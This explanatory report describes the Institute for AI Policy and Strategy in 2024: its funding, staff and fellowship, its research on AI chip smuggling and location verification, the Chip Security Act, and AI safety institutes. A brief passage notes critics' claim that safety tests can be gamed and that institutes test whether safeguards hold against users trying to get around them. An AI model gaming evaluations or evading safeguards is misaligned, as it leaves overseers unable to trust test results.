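# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2024

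## How IAPS was set up, funded and staffed, and its first fellowship

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a US-centred think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI (also called frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Rethink Priorities (RP), a research charity in California, launched it in 2023 out of its AI governance department, and 2024 was the staff's first full year under the new name. They wrote about the chips that advanced AI runs on, the government bodies that test it and the companies that build it, and they sent advice to US agencies.

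Governments had only just begun to act on AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of AI chips, the high-performance processors on which developers train and run advanced models. BIS runs US export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries or require a licence for it, and it tightened the chip rules a year later. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and gave federal agencies a long list of AI tasks. In the same week the British and US governments announced the first AI safety institutes (AISIs), technical government bodies that test advanced AI and study its safety, usually without power to regulate. IAPS set out to answer the kind of question that officials working on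 these policies might need answered, such as how a chip reaches a forbidden buyer or what a safety test of a language model can detect.

### A department under a new name

Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis founded Rethink Priorities (RP), the parent charity of IAPS, in 2018 to compare ways of doing good and to advise donors and charities on them. RP expected to have 72 permanent staff at the end of 2023, and it put 29% of that year's resources into animal welfare, 23% into AI and 16% into global health. When a reader later asked why the AI governance staff had disappeared from RP's team list, RP replied that they were working under a new banner that was better placed to have the impact RP wanted.

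IAPS's launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, sets out two aims for the institute, to produce research with concrete recommendations and to increase the number of people who work on AI governance. Some of the research would follow IAPS's own agendas, and some would answer decision-makers' immediate questions. Part of it would stay unpublished, so the institute's publications would not show all of its research. The staff worked from San Francisco, Washington, London, Oxford and elsewhere.

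IAPS began with three teams. The AI regulation team studied US standards, rules and legislation, including how to set up an agency to regulate advanced AI and how that agency could update its rules quickly but not blindly. It drew partly on lessons from other regulated industries. The compute governance team worked on policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centres it needs. It started with the export controls, studying their effect and which changes to the rules or their enforcement would be feasible. The international governance and China team studied possible international regimes for advanced AI, relations between China and the West, and technical and policy developments inside China.

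There was also a fourth strand, "lab governance", which covered how AI companies could make their systems safer through voluntary commitments, standards or regulation. Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, a page that reproduces programme descriptions from RP's 2023 tax return, lists it beside the other three. (The launch statement announces three teams but later refers to "the above four areas", so perhaps an earlier draft had a fourth team.) By late 2024 the two domestic strands seem to have merged. *Shaun Ee*, a staff biography at the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Policy & Standards team at IAPS that covered corporate commitments, standards and regulation together.

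### Was it independent?

IAPS had no legal status of its own. It operated under fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a registered charity holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it. According to IAPS's *Governance* page, the sponsor is Rethink Priorities (RP), whose operations department provides IAPS's operational support and whose board of directors IAPS answers to.

A sponsor's power over a project depends on the terms of the sponsorship. According to Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2024, RP has "variance power" when it legally owns the funds a project receives and has the final say over their use. It then treats the project as one of its own programmes and records the project's income and spending in its own books.

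IAPS seems to have been closer to RP than an ordinary sponsored project was. The same accounts separate "sponsored projects", such as the AI research groups Apollo Research and Epoch, from "core programs", such as animal welfare, and they list "AI Governance & Strategy" as a core programme. RP's tax return, Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), lists ten projects that RP sponsored, incubated or gave administrative help to in 2024, but not IAPS. Yet in its review of 2025, RP counted IAPS among nine initiatives that it supported through its Special Projects programme, which houses the sponsored projects. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the simplest explanation is that IAPS presented itself publicly as a sponsored project while RP's accountants still treated it as the department it had grown out of.

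IAPS had its own research agendas, its own fellowship and grants that donors made to it by name, and it called intellectual independence a core value. But its governance page listed nothing that would have stopped RP's board from overruling it on research. The two organizations also shared a leader for at least part of this period. Wildeford was co-chief executive of RP and a co-founder of IAPS, so an open dispute between them is hard to imagine.

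At the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities (RP) wrote that IAPS would become a fully separate entity in 2026, and that preparing for this had added to its operations staff's workload that year. When a reader asked for the reason, RP answered that both sides expected to achieve more apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support. It also described IAPS's work as mainly "DC-centered AI policy" and said that plenty of other AI work remained, for which it was starting its own AI Strategy team.

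The clearest sign that the spin-out went ahead is a change in who received the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for IAPS. The fund, which recommends grants on behalf of a few wealthy donors, supported IAPS in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds. The recipient was RP in the first two rounds and "Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Inc." in the 2026 round, so by then a separate corporation existed and could take grants directly. The grant list does not date the change, and a grant does not prove that every employee and contract had moved across, but the timing fits RP's plan.

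### Who paid

IAPS's programme spending was about $1.5 million in 2023, according to the tax-return text that Impala reproduces. RP's own figures support this estimate. Its audited accounts show $10.3 million in programme spending that year, including $3.4 million on Special Projects. IAPS's $1.5 million is about 22% of the remaining $6.9 million, close to the 23% that RP reported spending on AI.

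Rethink Priorities reported $15.9 million of programme spending in its return for 2024, $9.7 million of it on Special Projects. The rest falls into three lines of roughly $2.3 million, $2.1 million and $1.9 million, none of which the main form labels with a programme's name. IAPS is absent from the Special Projects list, which suggests that it belonged to one of these lines. If so, it spent at most about $2.3 million that year, excluding RP's general management and fundraising costs.

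Most of IAPS's traceable funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS to cover staff salaries and other running costs, including the development of researchers. The grant page is undated, but Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024) announces a further $828,049 and describes it as following support in January 2024, presumably the larger grant. The two grants total about $3.7 million. IAPS also received an unknown share of a $2.1 million grant to RP, which Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) lists as support for IAPS and five of RP's research programmes.

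The Survival and Flourishing Fund was a much smaller supporter. Its 2024 round brought IAPS $183,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Of the 2024 grants that these two funders made to IAPS by name, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95%. Gifts from individuals would lower that share, but probably not by much.

According to its accounts, Rethink Priorities (RP) still held $1,504,359 on 31 December 2024 that donors had earmarked for "AI Governance & Strategy". The accounts do not name IAPS, but the label is the old department's and RP's new AI Strategy team did not exist yet, so this was very likely IAPS's reserve. This balance is separate from the similar sum that IAPS spent in 2023. At the ceiling of $2.3 million a year, it would have lasted about eight months.

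In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI staff in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship programme called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article argued that one philanthropic network, with a strong prior belief in catastrophic AI risk, was gaining outsized influence in Washington and drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. They also pointed to the network's ties to leading AI companies. The same complaint could easily be made about IAPS, which studies catastrophic risks, advises the same officials and depended on the same funder.

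To protect its independence, IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, nor any that it believes might compromise that independence. Its funding comes from non-profit foundation grants and gifts from individuals. This policy is a real safeguard because IAPS writes about chip makers and AI developers, none of which can pay it for a conclusion. It also helps that Open Philanthropy's grants paid for salaries and running costs, not for particular findings.

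The policy does much less about concentrated funding. An institute that gets nearly all its known grants from one foundation has reason to care what that foundation thinks, even if nobody there ever asks for anything. The rule against corporate money also leaves indirect links to AI companies, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. The second funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is less of a counterweight than it looks. In 2025 its support for IAPS rose to $272,000 plus $300,000, all from Tallinn, but in the 2026 round it lists $475,000 for IAPS, of which $465,000 is from Moskovitz and $10,000 from Tallinn. The critics' premise that one source of money dominates holds for IAPS in 2024, though none of this shows that a funder distorted any of its research.

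### Who ran it, and how many they were

Wildeford co-founded IAPS and was its Chief Advisory Executive. When Davis became sole chief executive of Rethink Priorities (RP), RP announced that Wildeford would give up the post they had shared, stay at RP to work on AI projects and continue in his role at IAPS. RP later called 2025 Davis's first full year alone in the job, so the handover happened in 2024 or at the very start of 2025.

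It is less clear who managed IAPS day to day in 2024. An undated FAS biography of Zoe Williams gives her title as Acting Co-Director of IAPS. She had previously managed analytics and product teams in the technology industry. Shaun Ee, a former cybersecurity policy official in Singapore, led the institute's dealings with policymakers and industry and helped steer the Policy & Standards team.

Jenny Marron joined in October 2024 as Director of Policy and Engagement. According to *Jennifer Marron*, a biography at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, she had spent 20 years in foreign policy, national security and development. She had served on the White House National Security Council and led State Department teams working on peace processes and conflict stabilisation. Her diplomatic background was quite unlike the founders' and suited an institute that wanted Washington to listen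 to it. She became Executive Director in the second half of 2025, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. Wildeford became Chief Strategy Officer and Williams became Managing Director.

There is no reliable headcount for IAPS in 2024, but a rough guess is possible from RP's figures for the end of 2023. RP then had the equivalent of about 47 full-time researchers, and it noted that staff time was divided among subjects in much the same way as money. With 23% going to AI, that makes about 11 researchers, or 16 people including a proportional share of other staff. The true number for 2024 could easily be several higher or lower. IAPS (2025) reported ten new staff members in 2025, which would be very fast growth if this guess is right.

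### The 2024 fellowship

IAPS had promised in its launch statement to bring new people into AI governance, and the first fellowship was its most direct attempt to do so. The fellowship took twelve fellows and ran for three months, ending in October 2024. If the estimate of 11 researchers is about right, the programme roughly doubled the number of people doing research at IAPS while it lasted.

Few of the twelve were beginners, judging by the profiles IAPS published afterwards. Christian Chung had been a US government foreign affairs analyst for more than ten years and was studying for a doctorate at Princeton. Christopher Covino had been policy director for cybersecurity in the Los Angeles mayor's office and was now a contractor at the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Rida Fayyaz had managed technical projects at Tesla and Apple. Amin Oueslati came from the consultancy McKinsey, Ulysse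 Richard was a consultant to the UN's disarmament office, and Jamie Bernardi had co-founded BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI and its governance. Among the younger fellows, Romeo Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard and Tao Burga had just graduated from Brown.

Chung and Dean worked together on a problem familiar from arms control: a treaty limiting AI development would do little unless each side could check whether the other was complying. Dean examined how far the major powers can monitor one another's progress in AI, and the two of them explored how such detection methods might affect relations between states. Richard took a more modest approach to the same problem, mapping the confidence-building measures that states could realistically agree on to make AI development and deployment more predictable without a full treaty.

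Bernardi worked on cyber defence. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first, so he proposed practical terms under which AI developers could give defence agencies early access. IAPS returned to the theme in 2025 under the name "differential access", a strategy of shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Fayyaz drew up a taxonomy of safeguards for AI agents. Vinay Hiremath, a former software engineer, designed a method for auditing people's use of AI that outsiders could verify and that took account of users' privacy.

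Three other projects were on subjects covered at length elsewhere. Burga co-wrote a paper on security features built into AI chips, Sumaya Nur Adan studied the international network of AI safety institutes, and Covino drafted recommendations to US agencies.

Although IAPS focuses on the United States, three fellows, a quarter of its first cohort, spent the fellowship on European affairs. They worked at The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. Oueslati and Jonathan Schmidt worked on the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Oueslati led the society's contribution on identifying and reducing risks, and Schmidt focused on what developers must monitor after a model is on the market. Tereza Zoumpalova ran a public consultation of civil society groups ahead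 of the AI summit in Paris in early 2025.

The Future Society then hired all three, in Berlin, Brussels and Paris, which is the best evidence that the fellowship changed anyone's career. It is harder to tell how much the fellowship helped the others. Chung continued his doctorate and began a fellowship at RAND, Covino stayed at CISA and became a part-time adviser to IAPS, and Richard stayed at the UN. Bernardi was looking for a role in British AI policy. Hiremath joined the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, and Burga became a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. After his degree, Dean was to join the AI Futures Project, a non-profit started by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Fayyaz went to Microsoft, the only one of the twelve whose next job was at a large technology company. People with these records might well have found such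 posts anyway, and IAPS did not follow a comparison group.

Adan planned to continue at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and to keep working with IAPS on a platform for governments to share knowledge about AI safety. By the end of 2025 she was co-director of the Centre for AI Security and Access, a new group focused on giving poorer countries secure access to advanced AI. Rethink Priorities was the group's fiscal sponsor.

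The next round was much larger, with IAPS choosing 29 fellows for 2025 from more than 5,600 applicants, about one in 190. IAPS did not give the number of applicants in its account of the 2024 programme, so it is impossible to say how much of that demand was new. Public interest in AI policy had also grown a great deal between the two rounds, so the number of applications does not show that the programme had improved.

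## Chip smuggling and checking where AI chips are

US export controls take effect when a company sells a chip, but the chip can change hands several times afterwards. A firm in a permitted country can buy AI chips lawfully and resell them to a buyer in China, and the manufacturer and BIS may not find out. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, count only six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chip companies are better placed to check, but exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so they have an incentive to do the minimum checking that keeps them out of trouble.

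### How many chips reach China?

In October 2023 Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, and Michael Aird published *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an IAPS study of possible routes, quantities and countermeasures. There was little public evidence at the time, and journalists had found only small cases, of tens of chips each. Grunewald and Aird therefore estimated how many chips a concerted effort could bring in, and they gave even odds that the number would exceed 12,500 in 2024.

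By June 2025 Grunewald thought that such an effort was under way. In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, eleven times the figure in the 2023 study.

Grunewald and Fist estimated this number with a probabilistic model that extrapolates from the cases journalists had reported and allows for the chance that some reports are wrong. In one reported case, a smuggler handled an order for 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth $120 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. The researchers also searched Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. When sellers stated their stock, it averaged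 about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for single cards, which would imply roughly 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024.

The listings are weak evidence for the total number of smuggled chips, because several brokers can advertise the same chips and any of them can exaggerate. Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable. They are less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips. Their model does not support that much confidence, because its range starts at 10,000 and its median is not far above 100,000, so it must leave a substantial chance that the true number was below 100,000.

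The same estimates put smuggled chips at about 10% of the AI training computing power China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Smuggling would defeat much of the purpose of the export controls if the true share were near 40%, but would be only a minor problem if it were near 1%.

Later events have made large-scale smuggling harder to deny, but they have not established how large it is. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

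### Security features inside the chip

More inspectors would help, but some researchers wanted to get the missing information from the chips themselves. Onni Aarne of IAPS, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out this idea in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024. They use "on-chip mechanism" to mean a security feature in a chip or its associated hardware that can prove facts about the chip or limit what its owner can do with it. Such features are already common. For example, they block unauthorised apps on iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres.

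Similar features on AI chips could help officials enforce export controls or domestic rules, and perhaps one day verify a treaty. They could prove roughly where a chip is, or help a developer prove a claim about how it trained a model. They could also make a chip stop working or slow down unless somebody periodically renews its operating licence, a kind of digital permit.

How secure a mechanism must be depends on who wants to defeat it, and one that keeps a US cloud company honest might be useless against an intelligence agency. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish owners who would take little risk of being caught, such as US technology companies, from owners who would spend heavily on cheating if they could hide it. The hardest opponents are states that do not mind being caught.

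In December 2024, CNAS published another working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, by Fist, Vivek Chilukuri and Tao Burga, who was an IAPS fellow that year. It considers how such security features could help enforce the export controls.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, or at least not in a forbidden country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, describes how this might be done.

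Brass and Aarne preferred to locate chips by measuring how long a message takes to travel. This gives a much vaguer location than satellite positioning, to within perhaps 10 to 1,000 km rather than about three metres in good conditions, but it is harder to fake. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes them. Satellite signals also may not reach AI chips inside data centres. Locations based on nearby phone masts, wifi routers or internet addresses are easy to fake too.

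The check would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a unique secret key in the chip.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, and the signature proves that the reply came from this chip and not from some other device.
4. The server stops the clock, halves the time of the round trip and calculates how far away the chip can be.

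The calculation works because light travels through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. This gives the formula

D = T × 200

where T is the one-way time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres between the chip and the server. The true distance is usually much shorter than D. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and all of this adds to T. Ordinary delays therefore make the circle around the server too large, but they cannot put the chip outside it.

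Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with a server in Osaka and real measurements of internet delays. In their example, a Japanese company installs a controlled chip in Tokyo, and the chip responds in 4.665 ms. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 km per ms, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. This makes a location in China implausible, because Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka and a signal would need at least 6.8 ms to cover that distance, even along a perfectly straight cable. Part of North Korea is within range, but a chip there would be very unlikely to have such a fast connection.

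Suppose the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer who installs it in Shanghai. The answer now takes 24.24 ms, and the limit grows to 4,848 km. That circle covers much of East Asia, including much of China, so the measurement can no longer rule China out. It doesn't prove that the chip is there, because a chip in a permitted country with a slow connection might give the same result. An official would have to investigate further.

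Showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country is much easier than finding out where it is. It takes only an upper limit on the chip's distance from a server, as long as there is a server close enough to each permitted site. Brass and Aarne thought that a few servers would be enough for each large region far from China and Russia, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one for each major city or subregion. They also thought that the security hardware already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips could probably provide the rest of what was needed after a software update. They judged this kind of location check feasible in the near future and recommended adding it to chips as soon as possible.

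Brass and Aarne did not solve the more useful problem of general geolocation, finding a chip anywhere in the world without knowing in advance where to look. This might reveal a large undeclared cluster of chips, for instance. But it requires converting message delays into actual distances, and the internet is too irregular for that to be reliable. In the data they used, a message's round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away.

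Even in the narrow task, determined adversaries could distort the timings. One safeguard is to multiply T by 300 instead of 200, since light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, the fastest any signal can travel. But this makes the circle larger. The Tokyo chip's limit would rise to about 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai, so the check would fail to clear a chip that was where it should be. Brass and Aarne expected this to happen often with the stricter formula, perhaps in more than half of cases. They settled for an imperfect check that would catch careless smugglers and raise costs for the others, and compared it to a spam filter. This seems reasonable for commercial smuggling, where a shipment has to make a profit, but it is much less reassuring about a state that wants a few thousand chips for a military project.

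### Would it cost less than $1 million?

Brass and Aarne wrote that such a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. They expected to need several dozen servers at most.

Running three dozen servers for three years would cost between $270,000 and $810,000, so the claim holds. Five dozen would cost between $450,000 and $1.35 million over the same period, and could cost more than $2 million over five years. The claim is therefore plausible if the network is small or the cost per server is near the low end, but wrong if the network is large and the cost per server is near the high end.

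A bigger problem is that these figures cover only the servers. Staff would also have to write the software, protect the keys and follow up suspicious results, and a few engineers' salaries would soon exceed the cost of the equipment. The total cost might easily be several times higher. That would still be small next to BIS's annual budget, which was $191 million in 2025, so the omission barely weakens the case for trying.

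### Objections from chipmakers and privacy advocates

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandatory chip tracking in March 2026, calling it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wants such a mandate, later said that Nvidia's own representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The account alone would be weak evidence because Foster supports the mandate, but Nvidia has since made it more believable by expanding its own location tool.

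Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, argues that any required location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on these chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a related argument in August 2025, that kill switches and backdoors in chips would be a gift to hackers. The risk depends on what the feature can do. A chip that only signs a short message exposes little, and the manufacturer can build this function on security hardware the chip already has. But if chips shut down when they fail a location check, an attacker who gained control of the check could disable a whole data centre. Brass and Aarne propose only the signing feature for now, but they list remote shutdown among the things officials might later want.

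On privacy, Brass and Aarne say that their method would let owners prove a claim about a chip's approximate location without allowing invasive monitoring. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a mandate, also denies that the checks would enable government surveillance. These assurances are convincing for the narrow task of checking an approximate location, because a circle hundreds of kilometres wide reveals almost nothing about a customer. They are less convincing for general geolocation, which would be valuable because it could find computing clusters that nobody had declared. Brass and Aarne left open what oversight would be needed to protect civil liberties.

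Location checks could also hurt sales, since foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to an American server and buy Chinese ones instead. Supporters answer that if the government could check where chips were, it could allow more exports and would have less need to restrict whole countries. Chipmakers would benefit if the government did ease its restrictions, but Congress has so far proposed the checks alongside new export restrictions.

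### The Chip Security Act

The proposal reached Congress in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) introduced the Chip Security Act in the House with Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. Two months later, the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern.

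The original bill was close to what IAPS had in mind. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate text would, within 180 days, require covered chips to have built-in location verification before companies could export them. The Commerce Department would then spend a year studying further features, such as protection against tampering.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions, which give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and let it choose which kind. Location checks by message delay would satisfy the law, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, makes the sensible objection that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a dishonest buyer could move chips around before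 the auditors came. The choice of mechanism matters even more for IAPS's proposal, because Commerce could fully implement this version of the Act without using message delay to check any chip's location.

By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The final text was not yet public, so it was unclear how much choice Commerce would have. The same package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

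Nvidia had meanwhile begun to act without a law requiring it to. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It assesses location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it uses the same physical principle as the IAPS proposal. This is good evidence that Brass and Aarne were right about feasibility, at least for customers who cooperate.

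Nvidia's requirement is not yet evidence that location verification stops smuggling. Nvidia gave no starting date for it, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software covered just over 100,000 chips, fewer than the median estimate of what smugglers took into China in 2024 alone. A smuggler who buys through a shell company that is not a neocloud would also escape the rule. Grunewald and Fist had suggested that BIS close this gap by making regular proof of location a condition of importing the chips. If a chip then stopped responding, that alone would be a reason for suspicion.

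### Did IAPS shape the bill?

IAPS has claimed that it shaped the Chip Security Act. The timing makes this possible, since Brass and Aarne's report came out the year before the bill, and the bill's original requirement resembles their recommendation. But they had mainly urged chip companies to experiment voluntarily, whereas the bill made location checks compulsory. The similarity also does not show where the sponsors got the idea. CNAS had published on the same subject, partly with the same people, and when Foster defended the measures as feasible in 2026, he cited what Nvidia's representatives had told him. The later House text moved away from the IAPS proposal by making location checks optional. IAPS very likely helped make the idea respectable in Washington, but its influence on the wording is much harder to show.

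The same caution applies to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up a programme at BIS to pay whistleblowers for information about export violations and protect them from retaliation, as Rocco explains in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist recommended such a programme, modelled on one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, but senators had already introduced the bill that April, so their paper cannot have inspired it. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and it then needed House approval.

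## AI safety institutes and their Chinese counterparts

The job of the new AI safety institutes (AISIs) was to find out what AI models could do, so that governments would know. By the autumn of 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union each had one, or something like one. They differed so much that it was unclear what a government would be copying if it set up another. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) tried to clarify this in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, written for IAPS, by describing the three institutes that were most alike.

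### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" because they had a common origin and shared some basic features. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into an institute around the time of its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies without power to regulate, and they left most AI policy beyond safety to other agencies.

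"Safety" had a fairly narrow meaning here. In the declaration they signed at Bletchley Park, governments stressed deliberate misuse of the most capable models and loss of human control over them, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The institutes relied mainly on safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous or whether its safeguards hold. The British institute, for example, tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out long series of actions on their own, and whether they gave harmful answers when users tried to get around their safeguards.

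Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, all of which draw on these tests. In their research, the institutes develop the tests and look for ways to make models safer. In their standards work, they turn the findings into guidelines, such as the US institute's draft advice on preventing misuse, which IAPS commented on. Cooperation covers working with companies and other governments and building scientific consensus, for example through the international report on AI safety that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired.

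The three institutes fitted this description unevenly. Only the British one had published substantial work on actual evaluations. The American one had detailed plans, about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the British one had dozens of researchers and £100 million to last until 2030. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to use other institutes' tests. It had therefore opted out of much of what Araujo and colleagues count as a core function. The "first wave" institutes had more in common in their origin and purpose than in their work.

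The other four bodies were further from the model. The EU AI Office had a safety unit and planned to test models, but it also regulated the whole EU market under the AI Act. France's centre put more emphasis on innovation alongside safety. Canada had promised C$50 million but had published almost nothing about its institute. Singapore had refocused an existing research centre on safety, but there was little sign yet of how much its work had changed. Araujo and colleagues thought France might start a second wave of institutes that promoted AI's benefits as well as its safety, which could appeal more to developing countries.

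Araujo and colleagues don't explain how they gathered their evidence, but they rely heavily on official announcements, strategy documents and earlier surveys. This was probably unavoidable, because when they took their snapshot in August 2024, the oldest institutes were less than a year old. As a result, they often describe what an institute intended to do. Most of their overview table comes from *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a survey by the European think tank CFG, which warned that some institutes' stated goals might differ from their visible actions.

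### Too narrow, redundant or too close to companies?

Araujo and colleagues discuss three criticisms of the institutes. The first is that they were too narrow, though critics disagreed about what was missing. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London argued that developers can game safety tests, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in, for example, a hospital or a school. Some American groups complained that the focus on safety would hold back innovation and help China.

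Another worry was that the institutes would duplicate the work of standards bodies and the United Nations, or one another's work, since most of them did the same general kind of testing. Araujo and colleagues suggested that they specialise. For example, Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip industry, could work on compute governance, while Britain and Canada concentrated on research. The researchers also pointed out that some duplication is useful, because one institute may catch what another has missed.

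The hardest problem was the relationship with AI companies. An institute needs access to a model before its release for test results to influence that release, and neither the British nor the American institute could demand it. Companies sometimes gave access voluntarily. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the results also went to the American institute. But in April 2024 Politico reported that companies were failing to give the British institute the access it wanted. The institute denied this report.

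Araujo and colleagues thought that being transparent and leaving regulation to other agencies would help protect the institutes from industry influence. Transparency would help, but the lack of regulatory powers also makes an institute dependent on companies' goodwill. Araujo and colleagues conceded that combining technical experts and regulators in one agency could produce better rules.

### Could the institutes speed up standards?

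A month earlier, Kristina Fort, one of the three authors, had made a more ambitious case for the institutes. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Fort argued that they could help write international standards for advanced AI. Such standards are mostly voluntary, but they can become binding when a law refers to them. Fort wrote the paper at Pivotal Research, with Oliver Guest of IAPS as mentor.

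The main international forum is a joint AI committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Fort thought it was too slow for advanced AI. The committee takes up topics that its members propose, seeks consensus among dozens of countries and typically revises a standard every five years. It can revise a standard sooner, so the five-year cycle is weaker evidence of slowness than it seems, but agreement among so many members would still take time.

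Expertise was also a problem because most of the committee's members are general standards organisations that have to consult specialists in their own countries. In AI, many of those specialists work for the companies whose products the standards would cover. A safety institute could offer advice from people who understand the models and work for the public. Fort adds that ISO and IEC sell most of their standards to fund themselves, whereas an institute could publish its work for free.

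Fort compares three ways to organise work on standards. The countries that backed cooperation between institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024 could agree on standards among themselves. This would be quick and draw on expertise, but countries outside the group, especially China, might not accept the result. The United States and China could negotiate, perhaps with the other Seoul countries, on matters that build trust, such as plans for responding to accidents. The institutes could also advise their countries' delegates to the ISO/IEC committee, a route that is slow but has the widest support. Fort would use all three, for different kinds of standard.

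Fort's diagnosis is more convincing than the proposed division of labour. Fort rates each option high, medium or low on speed, legitimacy and expertise, but gives little evidence for these ratings. One example also seems misplaced. Fort would give shared methods for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to the ISO/IEC committee, the option rated lowest for expertise. Yet the US standards agency, NIST, had listed interpretability among the topics that needed more basic science first. A practical obstacle was also that most institutes had no mandate to set standards, and Britain had left that work to a separate body.

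### Whom to talk to in China

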